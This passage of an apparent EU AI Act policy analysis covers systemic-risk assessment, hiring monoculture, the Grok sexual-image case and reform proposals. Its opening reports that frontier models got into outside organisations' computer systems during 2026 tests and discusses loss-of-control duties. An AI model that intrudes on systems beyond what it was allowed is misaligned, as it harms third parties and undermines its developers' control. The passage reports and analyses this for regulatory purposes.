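*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into outside organisations' computer systems during tests in 2026, and that in OpenAI's case, a research model that only the company used had the broadest confirmed role.

The Code requires signatories to assess the risks of both loss of control and cyber offence, so a signatory would have to assess this hazard if the Act applies. Whether the Act applies is seriously disputed.

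The case against rests on several provisions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service only for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, even for its own use, but it applies to general-purpose models only once they are on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on what the AI Office can do about models still in testing.

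The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". According to Soares, Brussels has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required about an earlier testing incident. That reporting duty makes sense only if the Act can apply during testing.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines two arguments for covering models that a company uses only internally. One is that "placing on the market" includes supplying a model for use in the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines support this, since they give use for internal processes as an example. But the argument stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves hardly any difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

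He finds the other argument more persuasive. The argument is that, in practice, a model needs tools, permissions and an interface to be useful to staff, and these make it part of an AI system. When staff begin to use that system, the company has put it into service. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, so the duties for models apply.

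This argument works well for a coding assistant that hundreds of employees use every day, but less well for a model that has only run in a test environment, because nobody has put that model into service for its intended purpose. Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company might rely on that exception until something goes wrong and a model reaches other people's data. The duty to assess the risk would then begin only when the harm occurred, which would be strange.

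The Commission's position is strongest for a model that the company plans to release and weakest for one that it will only ever use in the laboratory. The hardest case is a model that the company uses to develop successors, because that work is both research and the core of the company's business.

The Commission may soon have to defend its view. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the Bloomberg report and the Commission's reply that it had only sent requests for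 information and was assessing the answers.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Framing a case this way would be sensible because the Commission could argue, without claiming that the Act covers every experiment, that a company which must assess its models' risks should have foreseen what could happen in its tests. Lawyers had already questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far.

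Even if the Commission wins that argument, its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market achieves little if the model was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has solved its safety problems.

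Most internal research tools are not on the Annex III list. If the developer used the same model to screen its own job applicants, Article 9 would apply to that tool from December 2027, but a private developer would still not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

### Environmental damage

Advanced models need a great deal of electricity and water. Hacker and colleagues cite research showing that consumption typically rises with a model's size, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use more energy per answer. This is good evidence of consumption, but the damage is harder to attribute to one model because it depends on where the electricity comes from and what else would have used it.

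Hacker and colleagues conclude that environmental damage qualifies as a systemic risk because the largest models do disproportionate harm, climate change affects the economy, and the Code lists the environment among the matters that providers must consider when looking for systemic risks.

The argument is again weakest on whether the risk is "specific" to the model's capabilities. Electricity use depends on a model's size and how many questions people ask it, not directly on what it can do. A badly designed model with mediocre abilities could use just as much. The argument is stronger for reasoning models, whose abilities depend partly on the extra computation. It is also unclear whether the damage spreads "across the value chain" as the definition requires. A software firm that builds on Orrin 2 adds to the electricity use, but it does not pass on a fault as it would pass on a bias.

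A provider could therefore give reasonable arguments for either decision. Whatever it decides, it must document the model's known or estimated energy consumption for the AI Office, which gives the office some basis for challenging a careless decision.

A deployer's FRIA is unlikely to help because Annex III lists uses, and the damage comes from the model's training and all its uses together. For high-risk tools, Article 9 may cover part of the problem, because under Recital 48 the Charter's commitment to environmental protection should count when judging how severe a system's harm could be. A firm that sells a recruitment tool could choose a smaller model for that reason, but it cannot change how Orrin trained the large one.

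### Why some of these gaps may be justified

Lawmakers deliberately left minimal-risk systems unregulated. Gasiola and colleagues explain that the burden of regulating them would outweigh the benefits. Hacker and colleagues want a broader definition of systemic risk, but they accept that a law may apply its duties to only some of the models that could cause such a risk. Limiting the duties this way can spare small companies, give everyone a clear rule, or concentrate enforcement where the danger is greatest.

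This argument is convincing for a café owner who hires two people a year. If a thousand such employers use the same recruitment tool, one careful test by the software firm will probably protect applicants better than a thousand forms filled in hurriedly by the employers. But the Act also exempts a supermarket chain that screens 100,000 people, and the argument is much less convincing there.

The argument is also weak for companion chatbots. Minimal risk is a residual category that covers every use lawmakers did not put elsewhere. Placement in it does not show that anyone weighed the dangers of emotional dependence and found them acceptable.

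A second reply is that the Code can cover several of these hazards without a change to the law. Its search for risks is open-ended, and the AI Office can influence it by publishing evidence, for instance that a new generation of models is making people dependent or that users are acting on false answers more often. But this would not help with ESM3, because providers carry out the search only for models with systemic risk. It also would not settle the dispute over research.

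Finally, a harm can be unlawful even if nobody had to assess it. The supermarket may not discriminate against applicants, with or without a FRIA. The AI Act itself bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts people's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A companion app that exploited children's vulnerabilities could break that rule even though companionship is not on the high-risk list.

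How much this helps depends on the hazard. A rejected applicant can sue, but she must first suspect that the tool treated her unfairly, and the employer may have no figures that would show it. The Norwegian man at least knew what the chatbot had written about him. Liability would be almost useless after a biological weapon had been used, so if the more worried researchers are right, the ESM3 gap is the hardest of the six to defend.

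## Harm that appears only across many deployments

Suppose ten public hospitals screen nurses' applications with tools built on Orrin 2. The model has systemic-risk status, and Orrin has treated discrimination as a systemic risk. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and by 2028 every one of the hospitals has to carry out a FRIA. All four questions in the test for gaps get a yes. A serious harm can still get through, because each hospital looks only at its own applicants, while Orrin looks at what its model does in tests and not at what happens to the applicants. *All figures for the hospitals are invented.*

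### Ten rejections from one model

Ten hospitals each invite half of their applicants to an interview and reject the rest. A nurse applies to all ten. If the hospitals decide independently, her chance of ten rejections is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If they all use Orrin 2 in the same way and it always reaches the same decision about her, either all ten invite her or all ten reject her, so her chance of ten rejections is 1 in 2.

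| How the ten hospitals decide | Share of applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1,024 |
| Five share a model, five decide independently | 1 in 64 |
| Five share one model, five share another, unrelated one | 1 in 4 |
| All ten share one model | 1 in 2 |

In every row, each hospital rejects half of its applicants, and applicants get five invitations on average. A hospital's own figures therefore don't change when the other nine adopt the same model. Its FRIA could be accurate and careful, with equal rates for men and women and a good complaints procedure, and still not show the problem.

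The nurses whom every hospital rejects may differ in sex and origin and share only a career path to which the model gives a low score. Article 15 of the Charter protects the right to engage in work, and exclusion from every hospital in a region clearly affects that right. But no single hospital owes anyone a job, so each could reasonably rate its own effect on the right as low.

Orrin misses the problem for a different reason. A model could pass Orrin's name-swap test perfectly and still reject the same half of the nurses ten times. Orrin could notice this only if it knew that ten of its customers' customers were recruiting from the same people.

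### Two points at every employer

A second kind of harm arises from scale alone. Suppose employers select 50 percent of applicants from one group for interview and 48 percent from another. The gap means 10 fewer interviews for the second group at a hospital that receives 500 applications from it, and 20,000 fewer across a million such applications.

The hospital would struggle to see the gap in its own decisions. With 500 applicants in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so a 2-point gap can't be distinguished from chance. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,800 applicants in each group. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use, would not flag the gap either. It calls for scrutiny when a group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most selected group's rate, and here the figure is 96 percent. A name-swap test is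 more sensitive, but a hospital that found the gap that way would still report an effect on only about ten people in its FRIA.

Thousands of mildly prejudiced managers could produce the same 20,000 lost selections without sharing a model, but human prejudice varies from employer to employer. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites a field experiment in which 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant in that market had a fair chance of reaching a less biased employer, which she would not have if every employer used the same biased model.

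### Monoculture and its effects

Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm or very similar ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models its effect on employers. Two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared ranking. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, and an error in the list hurts both. If each uses its own, the second firm's choice draws on new information.

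They proved that, under plausible assumptions, the shared ranking can be accurate enough that each firm prefers it whatever the other does, even though the two firms' hires are worse on average than if both had used their own rankings. Competition therefore won't necessarily prevent a monoculture, even one that harms the employers.

Bommasani and colleagues turned to the applicants. They use the term *outcome homogenisation* for the tendency of the same people to get a bad result from every decision-maker, and they measure it as a ratio:

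H = (share of people whom everyone rejects) ÷ (product of the individual rejection rates)

If the ten hospitals decide independently, H is 1. If they share a model that always makes the same decision about a given person, H is 0.5 ÷ 0.5¹⁰, or 512. Dividing by the expected rate distinguishes hospitals that refuse the same people from hospitals that simply refuse many people.

In experiments on three standard fairness datasets, systems that shared training data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model (a model that developers adapt to many tasks). Outcomes were more homogeneous when developers trained only a thin final layer on top of the model than when they retrained the whole model. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals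 Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) also found homogeneous outcomes in several deployed systems, and better models mostly did not reduce the problem.

### How alike different language models are

Buying models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

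They then simulated hiring with 20 language models and real CVs. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had selected applicants independently of each other, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. All the firms were filling the same job, so they were presumably right to reject some of these applicants as unsuitable.

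In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the point in training at which the agreement arises. They tested two versions of ten open models, each from a different developer. The base version had only its initial training on text, while the post-trained version also had the further training that makes a model a useful assistant. Each version made more than 120,000 choices between two invented job applicants, across 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age, and counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time.

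The base models excluded 5.6 percent of applicants in this sense and the post-trained models 17.3 percent. Ten independent coin-tossers would exclude about 1 percent. Most of the increase arose because the post-trained models gave more weight to qualifications, as employers want, so their assessments of who was better were more alike.

Age was the exception, with all ten post-trained models favouring younger applicants by 1.2 to 12.7 points. Post-training had made the bias worse in eight of them. Older applicants were excluded 20.1 percent of the time and younger ones 14.5 percent. The exclusion rate ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across the eight combinations of race, sex and age.

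The models were less consistent on race and sex. Most of those that Bone and colleagues tested preferred Black and female applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent paired CVs to fourteen models and found that those favouring white-sounding names also tended to favour male ones. A Black woman would face both biases in such a model, but might do well with a different one. An older applicant could gain much less by applying to an employer that uses a different model.

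### What happened to real applicants

These were all laboratory experiments in which the researchers chose the job advertisement, the prompt and the cut-off. Bone and colleagues gave every model the same instructions and short structured profiles instead of full CVs, so real tools may agree with each other less. Laboratory audits also cannot show whether the same people apply to several employers with similar tools, whether recruiters overrule the scores, or who gets the job.

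Other methods miss different things. A study inside one company can follow its real decisions but not what happens to applicants when they apply elsewhere. Researchers who send invented CVs to real employers learn who gets a call back but not which software made the decision.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tracks real people across employers, using 4.2 million applications made to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, scored them all. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm used the results to classify them as similar or dissimilar to people already doing the job. There were 555 algorithms, some of which served several positions. Employers usually rejected applicants whom the algorithm did not recommend.

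Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the average rate, about 3 percent would have got none. The study's headline result is that 4 percent of people who applied to ten positions were rejected for all ten, which is also more than chance would predict. But only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4 percent is about 21 people. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on more than 35,000 people.

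For comparison, they reanalysed 83,000 invented applications that other researchers had sent to 108 large US companies that did not share a vendor. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This supports the idea that the shared vendor caused the excess, though the two sets of jobs and applicants differed in many other ways.

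A 2-point gap is visible only in data combined from many employers, but combining data can also hide bias. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black people and 58.3 percent from white people, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But for about 11 percent of positions, its recommendations disadvantaged Black applicants enough to break the rule, and those positions received 26 percent of all Black applicants' applications.

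The games were not language models, and nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well. The study is good evidence that a shared vendor can produce correlated rejections in practice, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be with tools built on a model like Orrin 2.

### Why the harm may be smaller than it looks

The example of the ten hospitals assumes that each one rejects everybody below a fixed cut-off. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object to this assumption in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Suppose 1,000 nurses apply for 500 posts, 50 at each hospital. If all ten hospitals use the same ranking, the first hires the top 50, the second hires the next 50, and so on until every post is filled. A nurse rejected by one hospital can therefore still be hired by another. Ten different rankings would also fill all the posts, so 500 nurses are left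 without work in either case.

This reply is strong when applied to the number of jobs, but weaker for lending and public benefits, two other uses that can require a FRIA. A bank that wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant does not have to lend to someone else instead, and a city that wrongly refuses a benefit does not have to give it to another claimant. If ten banks share a model that turns down half of all applicants, those applicants may be unable to borrow anywhere.

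It also leaves open who ends up without a job. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm with an extreme bias would shut out a whole group, while a mixture of algorithms might not. But they point out that a mixture can also exclude a group by bad luck, even if no algorithm ranks its members last, and they conclude that neither arrangement is clearly worse. That seems right in the abstract, but if today's models are mostly biased against older people, there is less uncertainty about which group would lose than their argument assumes.

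Applicants can gain from a shared model. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, with 60 applicants and 30 single-person firms, those who found work got employers they liked better when all firms used one model. Under the shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random, so people with the time to apply everywhere had less of an advantage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. However, overall welfare can stay high even when every firm rejects the same people.

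In practice the ten hospitals would use Orrin 2 differently. Their software firms write different prompts and add different data, and recruiters can overrule a score. Suppose a recruiter at each hospital independently reinstates one in five of the applicants whom the model rejects. The share of applicants rejected by all ten hospitals then falls from 50 percent to 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 5 percent. If recruiters reinstate only one in a hundred, the share is still 45 percent. The lower reinstatement rate may be more realistic in mass recruitment, because the positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications each on average, too many for anybody to read the rejected ones.

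Pymetrics customised its algorithm for each client by training it on at least 50 of that client's own employees, but rejections still clustered on the same people. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the algorithms, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. However, an applicant would have needed to submit about 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

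The best argument for a shared model is that its developer can correct it once for everyone. If Orrin removes the 2-point gap, it restores 20,000 selections per million applications without any hospital having to fix the model itself. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination should be easier to find when outcomes depend on one algorithm than on dozens. But someone still has to look for it, and customers have to adopt the corrected version. An update can also spread a new fault just as widely, as the effect of post-training on older applicants suggests.

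### Who could measure it

Nobody who carries out either assessment has all the data. The table lists what each possible investigator would need.

| Who | What they can already see | What else they would need | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin | The model's answers, if customers use its servers | Which requests concern hiring, each employer's cut-off, final decisions, and a code that identifies the same applicant at different employers | Employers that use other models |
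| The software firm | Scores for applicants at all its customers | Final decisions, and permission to link applications | Employers that buy other tools |
| A market surveillance authority | FRIAs from deployers it supervises | The model and version in each tool, and selection rates by position and group, with sample sizes | Private employers that owe no FRIA |
| Researchers | Public data, and experiments with invented CVs | Linked records from vendors, final decisions, and evidence of how suitable the applicants were | Vendors that refuse access |

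Orrin's monitoring could in theory cover all this for its own model, but using a code to track job seekers from one employer to the next would create a register of who has applied where, and Orrin would need a sound legal basis to keep one. It could more easily run the same few thousand invented CVs through its customers' finished products to measure how far the products agree. This test would not show whom the hospitals hire.

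Hacker and colleagues distinguish single-model systemic risk from multi-model risk, in which different models fail in the same way. Even a perfect effort by Orrin would cover only single-model risk. The bias against older applicants looks like multi-model risk, which no developer can measure from its own logs.

An authority that pooled FRIAs would quickly learn how many deployers rely on the same tool and roughly how many applications it handles, but it could not work out how many people are affected. If ten hospitals each report 1,000 applicants, there may be 10,000 people in total, or the same 1,000 may have applied to all ten. Deployers also complete a FRIA before first use, so it contains predictions and test results instead of actual decisions, and Article 27 does not require anyone to combine FRIAs.

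An authority could compare answers without reading thousands of documents if the online form that the European Commission is planning had fixed fields for the model's name and for selection rates. Combining data on 500 applicants per group from each of ten hospitals would reduce the margin of error on a gap in selection rates from 6 percentage points to 2, and data from a hundred hospitals would reduce it to about 0.6. The authority would have to keep the figures for each position as well as the total, or it could repeat the mistake that hid the bias at pymetrics. Hospitals would also have to send updated figures after they started using the tool.

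An authority could test for people whom everyone rejects by sending the same 2,000 invented CVs, all for qualified nurses, to the tools at ten hospitals that each accept half. If the tools decided independently, about two of the CVs would be rejected by all ten. If 300 were, the authority would have good reason to ask what the tools had in common. Bone and colleagues recommend that central regulators run standardised audits of this kind, because a single firm can hardly detect the problem. The test requires no personal data, but it can't measure what recruiters do with the scores.

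Only linked records of real applications can answer that, and researchers have rarely had them. The agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information before publication but not block the findings. Access to the data ended on 31 December 2025. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data. Courts may bring some of the evidence together. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. The ruling does not establish that Workday discriminated, but the case concerns one vendor's effect on applicants to many employers, which no hospital's FRIA would cover.

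## Other laws that cover missed hazards, and proposals to change the rules

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could pick a photo of a real person and tell Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to undress them. The results then appeared on X itself. The case is a good test of how the AI Act works alongside other EU laws, because one corporate group supplied both the AI and the platform. *All figures for Orrin, the supermarket and the café are invented.*

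### What happened on X

X has used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Nobody has an exact count of the sexual images. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. LexisNexis reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated three million images of women and children within days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the same group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

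These estimates cover different groups of people, so subtracting one total from another does not give the number of children. "Sexualised" is also broader than "nude", which matters for the ban that followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA) for breaches unrelated to Grok |
| 26 January 2026 | The Commission opens a DSA investigation into Grok |
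| 7 May 2026 | EU legislators provisionally agree to ban AI systems that make such images |
| 15 July 2026 | The Commission accepts X's remedies for the earlier breaches |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

The Grok investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, more than ten months after it began. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) describes the €120 million fine, which did not result from that investigation.

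### What the AI Act required at the time

The duties of model providers had applied since August 2025, and xAI, which develops Grok, has signed the Code's safety chapter. Whether xAI had to assess this danger depends on which model made the pictures. If they came from a separate image model trained with far less than 10²⁵ operations, that model probably needed no systemic risk assessment, however capable the language model used with it was.

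If the model did have systemic-risk status, xAI had to consider such images but could have concluded that they were not a systemic risk, since much weaker models can make them too. Grok was unusual because it was built into X, where a user could make a picture and publish it to a huge audience in one step. A careful provider would have tested for that, because the Code requires tests to match the provider's planned integrations. Before August 2026, the Commission could not have fined a provider that didn't.

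The high-risk rules would not have helped even if they had been in force. Annex III does not list image generation, so nobody would have had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and a private user who generates a fake nude image of a classmate is not a deployer under the Act.

The Act also requires generative systems to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Marking may help platforms find the pictures, but it does little to help the people shown in them.

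### What the DSA required

Article 34 of the DSA applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess four categories of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

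The images on X fit at least three of these. A platform must repeat the assessment every year, reduce the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit. It must also assess any new function likely to have a critical impact on its risks before launching it. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists this pre-launch assessment among the duties X may have breached.

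Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that X had not assessed Grok in any of them. In one, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a low risk. In the reports, X treated the protection of minors mostly as checking ages and keeping children off the site, which does not protect a child whose photo someone else uploads.

X could reply that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle identifies three variants of Grok and argues that each is either part of X's service or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. Her argument is convincing for the chatbot inside X but less so for a separate app, and the Commission has not yet ruled. She wants the Commission to say clearly that a platform's risk assessment must cover any tool it has built into its service.

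The DSA's idea of systemic risk differs from the AI Act's in ways that favour people whose rights are at stake.

| | DSA, Article 34 | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Number of users | The model's capabilities, presumed from training compute |
| Which risks count | Four open-ended categories | Risks that meet a formal definition |
| Must the risk be specific to the most advanced products? | No | Yes |
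| Must it affect the Union market? | No | Yes |
| How the harm spreads | Among the service's users | Into products built on the model |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| What the public sees | The report, with redactions | A summary, if one is necessary |

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the DSA does a better job than the AI Act, even though it is the older law. Under the DSA, nobody has to prove that Grok is better than earlier software at generating fake nude images of people. But the DSA has no core definition of systemic risk, so platforms and regulators can argue about what belongs in each risk category. X's reports show how much a company can leave out.

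The DSA also covers some hazards that both AI Act assessments miss, but only in very large services. The provider of a very large search engine that puts AI answers above its results must consider the risk of false statements about candidates or private individuals. The provider of a very large social network with a companion chatbot must consider behavioural addiction, which the DSA's recitals mention. The provider of a companion app with two million users does not have to make such an assessment. Hacker and colleagues support designating ChatGPT's search function as a very large service, which would bring the chatbot partly under these rules.

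### The presumption in recital 118

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if a model is built into a very large platform that is subject to the DSA's risk rules, the AI Act's corresponding duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled". The presumption does not apply if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

The presumption makes sense because a company should not have to write the same analysis twice, and the DSA is the stricter law on threats to rights. But taking the presumption literally gives an absurd result for Grok. The DSA covers illegal content, so the images were not an uncovered risk, and xAI's duties would count as fulfilled even though X's reports never mentioned Grok. The better reading is that the presumption holds only if the platform has actually assessed the model. A recital also cannot cancel a duty that the Act's articles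 impose.

Hacker and colleagues' deeper criticism is that a model and a platform can together create a danger that neither would create alone. Suppose Orrin builds Orrin 2 into a large social network that it owns. Users make 5 million requests a day to undress somebody, and the model's safeguards stop 99.9 percent of them, so 5,000 pictures get through. If an average post reaches 200 people, those pictures get 1 million views a day. If the network's recommendation software shows shocking posts to ten times as many people, they get 10 million. The team testing the model sees a failure rate of one in a thousand, and a platform team that studies only ordinary posts sees a reach of 200, so neither would arrive at 10 million without the other's figures.

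In the Omnibus, the European Union largely confirmed the DSA's priority by making the DSA assessment the "first point of entry" for AI systems inside very large platforms. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards, and the Commission's DSA staff may ask it for an opinion. However, under recital 32 of the Omnibus, the authorities can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. So if Orrin told the AI Office about its failure rate, the officials examining its social network could need Orrin's permission to rely on that figure.

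### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The Omnibus also added two prohibited practices to the Act. One concerns realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such material. The recitals suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abusive accounts. A provider must also correct reported misuse.

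If Grok behaved today as it did in January, it would very probably violate the ban, since users needed only simple text prompts. The AI Office would enforce the ban in this case, because the same group makes the model and the system and runs the platform. National authorities enforce it against most other companies (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

The ban would still not have covered every picture, because for adults it excludes partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Software that puts a clothed colleague in a bikini therefore seems to fall outside the ban, even if the result is humiliating. An unknown share of the three million images may have been of this kind.

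The ban applies to AI systems, so a company that only publishes an image model for others to build on may also fall outside it. Euronews (2026) says the provisional agreement makes developers of large models directly responsible, but the final wording does not go that far. In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026) had warned against holding open-source providers liable for misuse if they had taken reasonable precautions, and legislators partly addressed that concern. The foreseeability test does not cover a system that produces the material only after "significant technical modification", and whether a corrective measure is reasonable depends on how the provider released the system.

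The ban does not require a written assessment, but a provider can hardly know what its system will foreseeably do without testing it. Testing is delicate for child sexual abuse material because creating it is generally a crime. The recitals mention red-teaming as a legitimate activity where national law provides a defence, so a provider should check the law of each country where its testers work before testing starts.

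Nine of the ten most popular "nudifier" websites were still online on the day the ban took effect, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament and reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. One day is too short to judge the ban's effect, and the Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

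Small sites may risk much smaller fines than the headline figure. Jarovsky points out that small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two maximums. A site with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000, and collecting that from an offshore owner could be difficult.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that most of the harm happens on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest duties bind the largest platforms. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography. They found live manipulated images of only eight of these 50 members, all women. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed their names or portraits beside links to nudifier tools.

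Their remedies include duties for app stores, payment companies and web hosts, and automatic removal of seized sites from search results. These measures would affect offshore sites that depend on companies the EU can regulate. But payment companies would have to monitor their customers, and cautious ones might drop lawful adult businesses too. A duty to act on sites that an authority has already identified would carry much less of that risk than a general duty to look for such sites.

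Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban when it had not enforced the DSA. The question is fair for Grok but not for the nudifier sites, because few of them could ever reach the DSA's threshold of 45 million users in the EU.

### Laws that act mostly after the harm

Four older branches of law reach some of the other hazards that escape both assessments.

| Law | What it can reach | Main limit |
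|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Sexual images of real people; false statements about a named person | Does not cover a false answer that concerns no identifiable person |
| Equality law | Biased CV screening by any employer | The applicant must first find facts that suggest discrimination |
| Consumer law | Companion apps that mislead or pressure their users | Covers dealings between businesses and consumers, so not recruitment |
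| Product liability | Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, from defective software | Discrimination or loss of privacy is not enough by itself |

The EU's new product liability directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It could help the family of a teenager harmed by a companion chatbot, if they can show that a defect caused the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which makes this somewhat easier to prove.

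All four mostly work through complaints, lawsuits and penalties after something has gone wrong. They can still prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to test its product. That incentive is weak when victims are unlikely to sue, as with the supermarket's rejected applicants.

Data protection law is a partial exception, since it requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before risky processing. EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, state that a DPIA is likely to be mandatory where a platform identifies systemic risks under the DSA. The duty depends on how dangerous the processing is, so it applies even if the platform overlooks the risk. The Commission has also proposed changes to data protection law, which were still under negotiation in July 2026,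 according to White & Case.

### Proposals to change the two assessments

The least disruptive proposal is to add threats to rights to the Code's four compulsory risks when it is next revised. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model would then have to test for these threats and set a limit for them. One objection is cost, but the more serious one is legal. The Code helps companies comply with Article 55, so it cannot easily demand more than the Act's definition of systemic risk covers. Companies that disliked the addition could also leave the Code.

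Both problems shrink if the new entries are narrow. Sexual images of real people, for example, are much easier to define and test for than "discrimination", which covers dozens of groups, languages and uses. The extra cost would also be small, because the ban already means that providers of image systems need safeguards against such images. Adding discrimination in recruitment would cost more but might protect more people, and tests for it already exist, such as swapping the names on CVs.

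Hacker and colleagues propose amending the Act to define systemic risk by how serious a harm is and how widely it can spread. The definition would no longer require an effect on the Union market or a link to the most advanced models, so a provider could not dismiss mass discrimination by arguing that older models discriminate just as much. Legislators would decide separately which models must be assessed, using thresholds such as training compute, benchmark results, release date or company size.

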